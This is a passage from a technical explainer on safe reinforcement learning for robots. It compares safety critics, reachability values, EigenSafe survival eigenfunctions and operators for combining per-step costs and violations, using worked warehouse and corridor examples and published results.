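The discounted numbers are still probabilities, but of a different event. Suppose that after each step the run continues with probability γ and otherwise stops, so that it lasts about 10 steps on average at γ = 0.9 and about 100 at γ = 0.99. The critic's value is then the probability that the robot fails before the run stops. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) interprets a discounted chance of arriving safely at a base region in the same way.

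A discounted score also mixes up how likely a failure is and how soon it comes. At γ = 0.99, a robot certain to fail in 69 steps scores 0.50, the same as a robot with a 50% chance of failing on the next step, although the first robot has time to turn round.

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by predicting a whole distribution. For each state, a network predicts the probability that the agent first reaches an unsafe state after one step, after two steps and so on up to a horizon, and the probability that it stays safe throughout. This distribution would separate the two robots. The agent receives it as part of its observation. On four robot and driving tasks, agents given the distribution learned faster and with fewer violations than agents trained with the same algorithms without it.

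Another option is to keep a single number and fix the horizon. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) label each recorded state of a simulated four-legged robot by whether the robot kept going for the next H steps, and train a critic to predict the label. After training the robot on flat ground, they tested it with stronger pushes on flat and uneven ground. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, gave the best compromise. At 50 steps the critic was harder to train and became too cautious on ground it had not seen, which lowered the return and sometimes the success rate. A long horizon makes the differences between cells in the corridor less clear even when the probabilities are exact, and it also makes a learned critic's predictions less reliable.

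This critic's output shouldn't be read directly as a failure rate, because Ju and colleagues draw a fixed share of every training batch from recorded failures. They do this because failures become rare as the robot improves. If 1% of states led to failure but half of every batch did, a critic with no other information would estimate the risk at 50%. This doesn't matter if the critic is only used to rank states, but someone who sets a threshold of 5% can't assume it means five failures in a hundred.

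### Which policy does the critic describe?

A critic learns from recorded behaviour, most of which comes from earlier, worse versions of the policy. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that this can make the critic too pessimistic, because a safe action looks dangerous if an unsafe one always followed it in the data. They instead train the critic on a policy that may take only actions the critic itself scores below a threshold ε.

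Mani and colleagues instead learn the score from many policies' experience. They argue that some states, such as driving in the wrong lane of a two-lane road, are unsafe whichever policy is in control. Learning from many policies should make the score easier to carry over to a new task, but the score then averages over past behaviour and doesn't predict the failures of any single policy.

The restricted critic worked well in simulation. Srinivasan and colleagues first let the agents practise where failure did no harm, then moved them to a harder task. An agent that had to reach a goal past two lava pits fell into a pit in about 1% of runs while learning. A four-legged robot that had practised at 0.3 m/s fell about 5% of the time while learning to run at 0.4 m/s, roughly a third as often as one trained without the critic. In the third task, a robot hand turning a cube dropped it less often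 with the critic than with any other method, but learned to turn it better with the unrestricted algorithm.

The threshold ε controlled how much risk the agent took. With ε = 0.05 the agent walked all the way round the lava, and with ε = 0.2 it took the narrow bridge between the pits.

The accompanying guarantee holds only if the critic is exactly right, the practice data cover every state and action the agent will meet later, every safe state offers a safe action, and any action that can lead directly to failure does so with a probability above ε. The threshold limits the discounted probability of failure, so the undiscounted chance of eventually failing can be well above 5%. A new kind of obstacle violates the assumption about the data, and Srinivasan and colleagues leave unfamiliar situations to future work.

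### What the best available control could achieve

The *reachability value* drops the robot's policy and describes what the best possible driver could still achieve. It starts from the signed distance margin with the sign reversed, g = distance − 1.0, so that high means safe. For each way of driving from the present state, take the smallest margin that ever occurs. The reachability value is the largest of these minimums, or in other words the worst margin under the best control. A negative value means that a violation is now unavoidable. *CrossSafe* (2026), a study of safety filters for robots with different bodies, gives the matching Bellman equation:

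V(s) = min{ g(s), max over a of V(s′) }

The braking robot from the previous section is 2 m from a person and can stop only at the point of contact. Its margin is +1.0 now, but if it can do no better than brake in a straight line, its worst margin ahead is −1.0, so V = −1.0. A robot parked at the same distance has the same margin now, but its V is +1.0. From 3 m, the moving robot could stop exactly at the limit, so V = 0. Because the minimum includes the present moment, V is also negative for a robot that is already too close but backing away, a case the index φ can miss.

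In the corridor, cell 1 is safe by the reachability value because a good controller can keep stepping right forever. But the robot that moves at random has a 0.625 probability of falling within three steps when it starts there. The reachability value is the better guide to whether a backup controller could still save the robot, while the probability is better for judging whether this robot will need saving if left alone.

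The two also treat chance differently. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual robust version, which assumes the best control against the worst disturbance. If a person may walk towards the robot at 1 m/s, the robot that brakes from 3 m no longer stops at the limit, because the person covers the remaining metre while it slows down. Such caution is sensible here, but suppose the corridor robot's wheels sometimes slip and carry it left whatever it tries to do. In the worst case they slip at every step, so the robust value marks every cell as unsafe, even if the chance of a slip is only one in a thousand.

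*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) rejects this yes-or-no view for random environments and instead estimates the probability that a policy will ever break the constraint. The paper also objects that the worst margin on a path doesn't change if the agent avoids a lesser violation earlier on that path, so it gives a learning algorithm little feedback. To test this, the researchers replaced the summed cost in their method with the worst violation, and the agents ran up much higher costs. This second objection is to using the worst margin as a training signal, and it doesn't weaken the margin as a description of whether escape is still possible.

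Computing V exactly is practical only for systems with few variables, so researchers increasingly learn it. The equation above doesn't guarantee that repeated updates settle on one answer, and the common fix, which Jaime Fisac and colleagues introduced in 2019, is again a discount:

V(s) = (1 − γ)·g(s) + γ·min{ g(s), max over a of V(s′) }

The first term mixes the present margin into the forecast, which can change whether a state counts as safe. If a robot's margin is +1 now but will unavoidably fall to −1 in n steps and stay there, the true value is −1, but the discounted value is 1 − 2γⁿ. At γ = 0.9, the discounted value is positive when the violation is seven or more steps away, so the robot counts as safe even though the violation is unavoidable. At γ = 0.99, this happens only when the violation is at least 69 steps away.

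*λ-Reachability* (2026), which applies such values to humanoid robots, notes that the discounted solution approaches the original as γ approaches 1. This helps little when training requires a γ of 0.99. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a different equation that preserves the boundary between safe and unsafe states and still leads to a single solution. In its numerical experiments, the boundary matched the one from exact methods.

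### Why survival for ever is a poor score

The probability that the robot never fails needs neither a horizon nor a discount, but it is useless as a score for most noisy systems because it is zero from every state. Suppose that from every state the robot has at least a 1% chance of failing within the next 1,000 steps. Its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is then at most 0.99, its chance of surviving 2,000 is at most 0.99², and this upper bound keeps falling toward zero as the number of steps grows. A state beside the stairs therefore gets the same score as one far away from them.

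Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, solve this by looking at how fast survival fades. They published a revised version, with tests on a real robot arm, in 2026. Let Z(t, x) be the probability that a robot starting in state x is still safe after t steps under a given policy. At t = 0 it is 1 for every safe state. Failure is permanent, so it is always 0 for the failure state. For later times,

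Z(t + 1, x) = E[Z(t, x′)],

where x′ is the next state. This is the corridor calculation again, with survival in place of failure.

The rule is linear, meaning that doubling all the old values doubles all the new ones. When a program applies such a rule again and again, the values usually settle into a fixed pattern across the states, and from then on the whole pattern shrinks by the same factor at every step. Mathematicians call the pattern the dominant *eigenfunction* and the factor the dominant *eigenvalue*. For large t,

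Z(t, x) ≈ c·φ(x)·γ^t.

Here φ(x) is the pattern, γ is the factor, and c is the same constant for all states. This notation is from Jang and colleagues, and its φ and γ are unrelated to the braking index φ and the discount γ.

For example, a robot moves along a short corridor where cell 0 is the stairwell, cells 1 to 3 are safe, and a wall beyond cell 3 stops the robot, so a step right from cell 3 leaves it where it is. If the robot is equally likely to step left or right, γ = 0.901 and c = 1.22. The pattern φ, scaled so that its largest value is 1, is 0.445, 0.802 and 1 for cells 1, 2 and 3.

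| Probability of surviving | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps, exact | 0.375 | 0.750 | 0.875 |
| 3 steps, approximation | 0.397 | 0.716 | 0.893 |
| 10 steps, exact | 0.192 | 0.344 | 0.431 |
| 10 steps, approximation | 0.191 | 0.345 | 0.430 |

After 100 steps hardly any robots survive, and only about 4 in 100,000 of those that started in cell 3 do. But a robot that started in cell 1 is still 0.445 times as likely to survive as one that started in cell 3, and that ratio no longer changes. The states can therefore still be ranked as the survival probabilities approach zero.

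The eigenvalue γ is the policy's score, and a policy is safer when its γ is closer to 1. With γ = 0.901, the probability of survival halves about every 7 steps. If the robot instead steps right with probability 0.8, γ rises to 0.992 and the probability halves about every 92 steps. A safe policy needs a γ extremely close to 1, since even 0.99 leaves less than a 2% chance of surviving 400 steps if c·φ(x) is about 1.

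The eigenfunction φ scores each state, with higher values meaning safer. The score is relative to the safest cell, which scores 1 whether the policy is good or terrible, so cell 2's score of 0.802 is not a probability. φ can therefore rank states under one policy but cannot by itself compare two policies. It also measures long-run safety. From cell 2, the robot cannot fall on its next step, but the approximation gives it only an 88% chance of surviving that step. The plain finite-horizon probability is better for a warning about the next half-second.

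### When the approximation holds

The 2026 version proves the approximation under three main conditions. The set of safe states must be bounded and include its edge. The probabilities of moving between states must vary smoothly from state to state. After some fixed number of steps, a robot that starts in any safe state must have a chance of being in any part of the safe set. Jang and colleagues argue that joint limits satisfy the first condition and that noise satisfies the other two.

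They also give an example that breaks the last condition, in which a system jumps back and forth between two states and fails with probability 0.5 at each jump. After any fixed number of steps it can be in only one of the two, so the values need not settle. In this example the chance of survival still halves at each step, because both states carry the same risk. But if the chance of surviving the jump is 0.9 from one state and 0.1 from the other, the first state is nine times as safe as the second over one step, equally safe over two, nine times as safe over three, and so on, so no fixed pattern can describe their relative safety.

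Separate regions are a more practical concern. If a warehouse has two halls with no door between them and one hall is much safer, the dominant pattern covers only the safer hall, so every spot in the other hall scores zero, even those far from any danger. Tasks that move in one direction have a similar problem, because a robot that has put down its parcel doesn't return to the state it was in before picking it up.

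### Tests of EigenSafe

For larger systems, Jang and colleagues train a neural network on recorded steps. The network scores a state together with an action, so it can compare the robot's possible next actions. A state's *criticality* is how much the choice of action matters there. Training pushes the score after each step towards γ times the score before it, while adjusting γ and keeping the largest score near 1. This method needs no artificial discount and resembles a standard way of finding the dominant pattern, which is to apply the rule, rescale and repeat.

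The 2025 version tested this on a simple simulated object with limits on its position and speed. With random disturbances, the learned eigenvalue was 0.9652. At 20 steps per second, the chance of survival would then halve about every second. A reachability method with a discount of 0.99 found no safe states in the same noisy system. Without disturbances, both methods found sensible safe regions, but EigenSafe learned an eigenvalue of 1.0042. The true value cannot exceed 1, because the chance of having survived so far cannot grow. An excess of 0.0042 is a serious error for an index that has to distinguish 0.99 from 0.999, and it overstates safety. The paper reports that learned eigenvalues often exceeded 1.

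For the revised version, Jang and colleagues trained agents on four simulated tasks. A running robot had to keep its body low, a hopping robot had to keep its body high, a spacecraft had to land within limits on speed and tilt, and a four-legged robot had to carry a ball on a plate. Episodes lasted up to 200 steps in the first task and 400 in the others. They compared EigenSafe with an unconstrained algorithm and two safe ones, including Ganai and colleagues' method, training each four times. EigenSafe had the best combination of total reward and number of steps before the first failure in all four tasks. Jang and colleagues attribute this to its more accurate safety scores. They may be right, but they measured how the finished agents behave and did not compare predicted survival with observed survival.

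The experiment on a real robot arm tests the score more directly. The arm had to pick up a bowl of almonds and pour them into a pan, and any spill or collision counted as a failure. The training data were 150 successful demonstrations and 203 failed ones. At each moment, a policy that imitated the demonstrations proposed 50 actions, EigenSafe ranked them by safety, and the arm carried out the one at a chosen rank. The researchers ran 20 trials at each of ranks 1, 10, 25, 40 and 50.

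From rank 10 downwards, lower-ranked actions led to less success and more failures, as expected if the score is informative. Rank 10 even did better than a policy trained only on the successful demonstrations. In one failed run without the filter, the score dropped when the gripper took a poor hold on the bowl, some time before the almonds spilled.

Rank 1, the action with the highest safety score, was an exception and did worse than rank 10. Jang and colleagues explain that the top-ranked action is more likely to differ from everything in the demonstrations, where the score is unreliable. With 20 trials per rank, one spill changes a result by 5 percentage points, so the exact order of neighbouring ranks is uncertain. The theory also gives limited support here. It requires that every safe state can follow every other, and the task seems to break this condition because poured almonds don't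 return to the bowl.

The method also needs examples of failure to learn from. The researchers deliberately collected at least 50 examples of each of four kinds of failure, including scraping the table and pouring beside the pan. This is easy to do with almonds. For collisions between a warehouse robot and people, the examples would have to come from a simulator or from rehearsals with dummies, so the score would reflect those conditions rather than real ones.

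## How should scores be combined over time?

An index gives one number for each step of a run. Comparing two runs, or setting a limit for a learning algorithm, requires an *operator*, a rule that combines those numbers into one score.

### One episode, seven scores

In the warehouse episodes from the first section, the robot stays slightly too close throughout episode A, touches a person at the last step of episode B, and makes five brief approaches in episode C. Seven common operators give the following scores, where x₁ to xₙ are the shortfalls at each step.

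| Operator | Calculation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mean | sum divided by n | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Discounted sum | x₁ + γx₂ + γ²x₃ + …, with γ = 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Maximum | largest x | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Count | number of steps with x above 0 | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Longest run | most steps in a row with x above 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Survival probability | (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ) | 0.35 | 0 | 0.33 |

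The last row needs a failure probability p for each step. For the sake of the arithmetic, we assume that each shortfall is the chance of an injury, so contact means certain injury and a distance of 0.9 m means a one in ten chance. High values mean safety in that row but danger in all the others.

The sum and the mean are each the same for all three episodes. The count and the discounted sum rank episode B as the safest, although it is the only one in which the robot hits somebody. The maximum and the survival probability rank it as the least safe.

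The count is more common than it looks, because adding up binary costs such as Safety Gym's gives the same number. The robot that touches a person then has a total cost of 1, while the robot that stays 10 cm too close has a total of 10.

The discounted sum favours episode B because the contact comes late, when its weight is only 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39. If the robot touched the same person at step 1, the score would be 1.0, the worst of the three. Discounting helps learning algorithms, but an injury at the end of a shift is as bad as one at the start.

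Discounting also changes how much cost a budget allows. A steady cost of 0.025 per step adds up to 25 over 1,000 steps, but the discounted total at γ = 0.99 is 2.5. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues define the constraint as a limit on discounted cost, then judge the finished policies by their undiscounted cost. Reporting undiscounted cost is sensible, but a budget of 25 allows a different cost per step under each measure.

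### What happens when the episode changes

Episodes differ in length and in why they end. A good operator's result shouldn't depend on differences unrelated to danger. The next table shows three variants of episode C: one adds ten idle steps at the end, one moves the five breaches into the first five steps, and one ends after step 5 because the robot tips over.

| Operator | Original | Ten idle steps added | Breaches in a row | Ends after step 5 |
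|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Mean | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Discounted sum | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Maximum | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Count | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Longest run | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Survival probability | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.51 |

Idle steps lower the mean. A robot could halve its mean score by parking in an empty corner for as long as it had worked, even though it had approached people just as many times. Only the discounted sum and the longest run depend on the order of the steps.

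The last column is the most worrying because four of the seven scores improve when the robot falls over. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) describes a real case of this with a simulated hopping robot that has a speed limit and whose episodes can end early. In the first third of training, one algorithm had lower total costs than another, but its episodes were also much shorter. One remedy is to add a cost for the ending itself, as CRAX does for falls in its task where a two-legged robot walks along a path with hazards.

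Operators also differ in whether a good step can make up for a bad one. Shortfalls never go below zero, so a safe step can't cancel a breach, although the sum still treats ten slight breaches as equal to one collision. Signed margins can cancel out when summed. If the robot spends nine steps 3 m from everybody, at −2.0 each, and then touches someone, at +1.0, the sum is −17 and the episode looks very safe, but the maximum is +1.0, which reflects the contact. For an episode without any breach, the maximum signed margin shows how close the robot came to breaking the rule.

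The maximum ignores how often and for how long a shortfall occurs. One contact gets the same score as fifty, and a single moment at 0.9 m gets the same score as a whole episode at 0.9 m. The maximum is also the operator most sensitive to faulty sensor readings. One false reading of 0 m in 1,000 steps raises the mean shortfall by at most 0.001, but it sets the maximum to 1.0.

### When to multiply survival probabilities

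Suppose a robot that has survived so far always has a 1% chance of failing at the next step. Its chance of surviving 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a 99% chance of surviving 100 steps, its failure chance can be at most about 0.01% per step. EigenSafe's eigenvalue is the long-run version of the per-step survival probability, which is 0.99 in the first example.

The multiplication is always valid if each probability is conditional on having survived the earlier steps. If the probabilities are not conditional on earlier steps, it is valid only when the steps are independent. Suppose one robot in a hundred has a misaligned sensor and breaks the distance rule at every step, while the other 99 never break it. At any given step, 1% of the robots are in violation, but 99% complete the whole run without a violation. If instead each of the hundred robots breaks the rule exactly once, each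 at a different step, the rate is still 1% at every step, but no robot completes the run without a violation. A rate of 1% per step is therefore compatible with any share of clean runs from 0% to 99%.

Multiplying overlapping forecasts causes another error, because it counts the same risk more than once. If a robot has a 10% risk of collision at a blind corner, a critic that looks three steps ahead may give a risk of 0.1 at each of the last three steps before the corner. Multiplying the three survival chances gives 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, although the robot has a 90% chance of getting past. The product should therefore include only single-step forecasts.

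The conversion from index to probability also matters a good deal. In the first table, the product separated episode B from the others because contact counted as certain injury. If every probability were a tenth as large, the survival probabilities would be nearly equal, at 0.904, 0.900 and 0.904. When the probabilities are small, the product is close to one minus their sum, so it has nearly the same weakness as the sum.

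### Limiting the worst step

A designer worried about collisions would want to limit the cost at every step. This requires a separate constraint for each step, and the computing effort then grows almost as fast as the cube of the episode's length. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) limits the largest cost in the episode instead.

The difficulty is that standard learning algorithms work with sums. They estimate the total from one state by adding the next cost to the estimated total from the following state, and a maximum doesn't split up that way. The method therefore keeps a record of the largest cost so far and charges the agent only when a step exceeds it:

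charge = max(cost − largest cost so far, 0)

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Largest cost before this step | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Charge | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The charges add up to 0.5, the maximum cost. The state has to include the record, because otherwise the charge would depend on the past and the process would no longer be Markov. The charges must also be undiscounted, or their sum would be less than the maximum.

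The algorithm then works much like Constrained Policy Optimization. Each update changes the policy only slightly and uses episodes from the old policy to estimate the expected maximum cost under the new one. Zhao and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error of this estimate. The bound grows with the length of the episode and the size of the policy change. If the estimate plus this bound stays below the limit, the true expected maximum does too. In one test, this sum was within about 0.001 of the true value, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.05. The working program approximates the update, so the guarantee strictly applies only to the idealised version.

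Learning to predict the charges is difficult because nearly all of them are zero, including every charge after the worst step in an episode. A network can therefore achieve a low error by always predicting zero. To prevent this, the researchers discard enough zeros to leave equal numbers of zero and nonzero charges. In a test with a simulated drone, this gave a higher reward and a cost close to zero.

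The experiments compared the new method with an unconstrained algorithm and seven safe ones on an extended version of Safety Gym. The robots included a swimmer, a drone, and machines with two and four legs. Every safe algorithm had a cost limit of zero. Only the new method brought the average cost per episode close to zero on all of these robots.

The result is good evidence for the algorithm but weaker evidence for the choice of operator. Costs can't be negative, so requiring an expected sum of zero is the same as requiring an expected maximum of zero, since both mean that the robot never incurs any cost. The experiments therefore suggest that the maximum is easier to reduce to zero than the sum. They don't test limits above zero, where the two requirements allow different behaviour.

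A policy can rank differently depending on whether its costs are summed or averaged. On a humanoid robot, the new method had the lowest mean cost per step, but its sum per episode was higher than that of several competitors. The robot took long detours around the hazards, and the extra steps lowered the mean but added to the sum. If people are exposed to the robot for as long as each task lasts, the higher sum is a drawback of the detours.

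### Averages of maxima

The guarantee covers the expected maximum, which is an average over episodes. An expected maximum of 0.1 could mean that the robot comes within 0.9 m of somebody in every episode, or that it keeps its distance in nine episodes out of ten and touches somebody in the tenth.

The order of averaging over episodes and taking the maximum over steps also matters. If the robot touches somebody once in every ten-step episode, at a random step, the average shortfall at each step is only 0.1. A limit of 0.1 on this average would therefore allow a collision in every episode. Taking the maximum shortfall in each episode first, then averaging over episodes, gives 1.0, which shows that every episode includes a collision.

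Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, add the spread between episodes to the constraint:

mean of the maxima + k × variance of the maxima ≤ limit

A larger k makes the constraint stricter. They prove that the left-hand side is an upper bound on the maximum in at least a share

1 − 1 / (k²ψ + 1)

of episodes, where ψ is the smallest variance that can occur. The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution.

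For example, a robot might either keep its distance or touch somebody. If contact happens in a share q of the runs, the maxima have mean q and variance q(1 − q). With a limit of 0.1, the plain expected maximum allows contact in 10% of runs, while the stricter constraint with k = 10 allows it in about 0.9%. That is a large improvement, but one collision in 110 runs would still be far too many in a warehouse. The value of k is also hard to choose because variance has squared units, so converting the distances from metres to centimetres makes the constraint much stricter for the same k.

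### From one episode to many

Judging a policy requires combining the scores of many episodes, which raises much the same issues as combining the scores of steps. Suppose two robots each complete 100 runs, and each run's score is its largest shortfall. The steady robot comes within 0.9 m of somebody in every run. The erratic robot keeps the required distance in 90 runs and touches somebody in the other 10.

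| | Steady robot | Erratic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Share of runs with a violation | 100% | 10% |
| Mean of the worst 10% of runs | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Mean of the worst 20% of runs | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Mean of the worst 50% of runs | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Like the count within an episode, the share of runs with a violation gives a better score to the robot that hits people. The mean of the worst runs is the *conditional value at risk*, which also has a long history in finance. Its level α is the share of runs counted as the worst. At α = 100% it equals the ordinary mean, and as α shrinks it approaches the single worst run. The 139 for the worst tenth of episodes in Tetteh and Fleming's test was a conditional value at risk with α = 10%.

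The usual definition of conditional value at risk first finds the *value at risk*, which is the threshold that a run exceeds with probability α, and then averages all runs at or above that threshold. This can give the wrong answer when many runs tie, which is common in safety tests because many runs have a cost of zero. For the erratic robot at α = 20%, the threshold is 0 and every run is at or above it, so the definition taken literally gives the ordinary mean of 0.1. Sorting the runs and averaging the worst 20 gives the correct value of 0.5. The notation can also cause confusion, since some authors write 0.1 for the worst tenth and others write 0.9.

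Published results contain such reversals too. Eckel and colleagues tested finished policies on a task in which a simple robot steers towards goals among hazards. Constrained Policy Optimization had a mean cost of 42.6, lower than the 57.1 of an algorithm called SAC-Lag. But over the worst half of episodes, the mean was 85.2 for Constrained Policy Optimization and 83.0 for SAC-Lag. Since 85.2 is exactly twice 42.6, the better half of Constrained Policy Optimization's episodes must have had no cost. SAC-Lag's costs were spread more evenly. With three training runs and ten test episodes for each, the gap of 2.2 between the worst-half means could easily be chance, but the difference in how the costs were spread is large.

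*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal for finished policies on a swimming robot with a speed limit. One policy had a slightly lower mean cost than another (21.3 versus 22.4) but a higher violation rate (38% versus 28%).

The tail is harder to measure than the mean. In 100 test episodes, the worst tenth is only ten episodes, and a single bad one can change the result a lot. Evaluators need thousands of episodes to get a reliable figure for the worst 1%.

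### Measuring long breaches during training

The operators so far apply to finished policies, but a robot that learns in the real world can also hurt people while it is learning. Ray and colleagues' cost rate covers this period, but it doesn't distinguish one long breach from many short ones. In an example from Eckel and colleagues, two paths around a forbidden circle have similar total costs, but the longest stay inside the circle is eight steps on one path and three on the other.

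Their measure is the *expected maximum consecutive cost steps*, or EMCC. It takes five steps to calculate:

1. Choose a part of the training, such as the first third.
2. In each episode, find the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost, and divide it by the length of the episode.
3. Take the largest of these values in each batch of episodes that the algorithm collects between updates.
4. Keep only the highest batch values, for example the top tenth.
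5. Average the values that remain.

For the warehouse episodes, the second step gives 1.0 for A and 0.1 for both B and C. If the three form one batch, the batch's value is 1.0, which comes entirely from A, where the robot stays 10 cm too close. The measure depends only on how long a breach lasts, not on how severe it is.

Eckel and colleagues tested the EMCC on a simple task of their own, in which an agent tries to get close to the centre of a forbidden circle. Episodes last up to 50 steps and the cost budget is 5. On the hardest level, Constrained Policy Optimization and WCSAC, an algorithm that limits the conditional value at risk, both had a cost rate of 0.11. But in the last third of training, the EMCC was 0.20 for Constrained Policy Optimization and 0.50 for WCSAC. They conclude that Constrained Policy Optimization explored more safely.

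The difference is probably real, because the calculation is biased against Constrained Policy Optimization, which still scored better. Constrained Policy Optimization collected ten episodes per batch and WCSAC collected one, and the worst of ten episodes is usually worse than a single episode. If one episode in ten contains a long breach, about 65% of batches of ten contain at least one such episode. EMCC values are therefore not directly comparable between algorithms with different batch sizes.

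A good EMCC during training doesn't guarantee a safe policy at the end. After training on the same level, the policy from Constrained Policy Optimization had a mean cost of 8.3, well over the budget, while WCSAC's had a mean cost of almost zero. The measure failed most clearly with TRPO-Lag, which had the lowest EMCC in the last third of training on three of the four levels. It had learned to ignore the constraint and drive straight through the forbidden circle. On one level its mean cost was 9, and nine steps in a row out of 50 give 0.18, exactly its EMCC. The score was good because each crossing was short, even though the agent crossed the circle in episode after episode. Eckel and colleagues recommend reading the EMCC together with the total cost, which reveals this behaviour.

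Dividing by episode length helps correct for episodes that end early. In the hopping task, the algorithm with short episodes and low total costs had an EMCC of 0.85 in the first third of training, compared with 0.76 for the other algorithm. But dividing by length also brings back the problem of dilution, because idle steps at the end of an episode lower the score.

### Time spent over budget

Many safe reinforcement-learning algorithms multiply the cost by a penalty weight and subtract the result from the reward. They raise the weight while the cost is over budget and lower it while the cost is under. The weight reacts with a delay, so the cost tends to swing above and below the budget. The final policy may look safe only because training stopped while the cost was under budget.

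Tomilin and colleagues measure these swings by the *cumulative violation*. At each point in training, they take the amount by which the average episode cost exceeds the budget, or zero if it doesn't. They average these amounts over all of training and divide by the budget, so 0.5 means the average excess was half the budget. Unlike the cost rate, this measure doesn't let cautious periods offset dangerous ones. However, a short, large excess can score the same as a long, small one. With a budget of 25, a cost of 50 for a fifth of training gives 0.2 if the cost stays within budget the rest of the time, and so does a cost of 30 throughout.

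On the easiest level of CRAX, the method P3O learned fastest on average but also had the highest cumulative violation on most tasks. On a task where a humanoid robot has to respect a speed limit, P3O's average excess was more than the entire budget. Three of the four methods exceeded the budget during training on that task, but all four met it at the end, so a table of final costs would not show these violations. On two other tasks, every method scored zero, but even an unconstrained algorithm ended within the budget on those tasks, so the zeros are not evidence of caution.

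*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) uses three measures of the same behaviour. It divides training into 500 epochs of 20,000 steps and counts an epoch as a violation if its average episode cost is over budget.

- *Violation frequency* is the share of epochs in violation after the first 30% of training.
- *Time to safety* is the average number of epochs from the start of a violation until the cost is back within budget.
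- *Reward preservation* is the return after the recovery divided by the return before it.

Their algorithm, CSPO, makes smaller corrections where a small change of policy has a large effect on the cost, so that it doesn't overshoot. The first two measures give opposite rankings on HalfCheetah, a task with a running robot. CSPO averaged about 40 violations but took 8.2 epochs to recover, while a competitor, APPO, averaged about 84 violations but took 3.2 epochs. If the violations are counted in epochs, CSPO had roughly five long lapses and APPO had roughly 26 short ones. Which is better depends on the harm. The short lapses may be worse if each one starts with a collision, but the long ones may be worse if people have to stay away from the robot until it recovers.

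The methods differed less clearly in reward preservation. On HalfCheetah, all six had values between 0.99 and 1.03, but on a hopping task, a standard method kept only 82% of its return.

Violations can also become less frequent without becoming much smaller. Zhang and colleagues tested a new way of adjusting the penalty weight while a simulated car learned to push an object. With one learning algorithm, it lowered the violation rate from an earlier method's 62% to 42%, but the average size of the violations only fell from 12.4 to 11.7. With another algorithm, the rate only fell from 52% to 47%, while the average size fell from 7.3 to 2.9. Reporting only the rate would make the first improvement look much more important than the second.

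Cumulative violation and CSPO's measures both start from each epoch's average episode cost. An epoch with an average of 24 counts as safe under a budget of 25, even if one episode had a cost of 139. For a robot that learns among people, the conditional value at risk within each epoch would be a better starting point.

A stricter approach, described in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), requires every policy the robot tries, from the first episode of training onwards, to keep its expected cost within the budget. A single episode can still exceed the budget. The program learns several plausible models of how the robot moves and accepts a policy only if it meets the constraint in all of them. The guarantee holds with high probability and requires enough prior knowledge to find at least one safe policy before training begins.

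### Matching the operator to the harm

Each operator suits a particular question about harm.

| Question | Operator |
|---|---|
| How much harm builds up in total? | Sum |
| How much harm occurs per unit of time? | Mean |
| How bad was the worst moment? | Maximum |
| For how many steps did the robot break the rule? | Count |
| How long did a breach last without a break? | Longest run |
| How likely is a run without any failure? | Product of conditional survival probabilities |
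| How much harm occurs before a run that may stop at any step ends? | Discounted sum |
| How many runs include a violation? | Share of episodes in violation |
| How bad are the bad runs? | Conditional value at risk |

The sum suits radiation, because exposure accumulates. For a motor that overheats after a minute above its rated load, the longest unbroken run of overload is the better measure, since the motor cools during breaks. The maximum or the survival probability suits collisions. The discounted sum fits few real harms, because it requires an episode to be equally likely to end at every step.

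The maximum only requires that a higher index value means more danger, while the sum requires that equal amounts of the index mean equal amounts of harm, so that ten shortfalls of 0.1 m are as bad as one contact. If they aren't, it may be better to change the index than the operator. Squaring each shortfall before adding them up gives 0.1 for episode A, 1.0 for episode B and 0.2 for episode C, the same values as the maximum. Unlike the maximum, this sum still rises with every further breach, and standard algorithms can use it without tracking the worst step so far. CRAX squares costs on its path-walking task, where stepping into the middle of a hazard incurs a far higher cost than grazing its edge.

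For the warehouse robot, a sensible report would give the share of runs with any contact and the conditional value at risk of each run's largest shortfall. The first figure measures the injuries the constraint should prevent, and the second is still informative when there are none.

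## Can scores for single states be learned from judgements of whole episodes?

The warehouse rule of 1.0 m is easy to write down, but a rule against aggressive lane changes or risky overtaking is much harder, as Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) point out in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*. Most people could watch a recording of a drive and judge whether it was acceptable. Several research groups use such judgements to infer a score for each step.

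### One label, many explanations

Suppose a robot speeds up, cuts a corner and parks, and a reviewer marks the whole run as unsafe. A model gives each of the three steps a credit between 0 and 1 and multiplies the credits, like survival probabilities, to predict the chance that the run is safe. At least four sets of credits give the same prediction.

| Explanation | Speeding up | Cutting the corner | Parking | Product |
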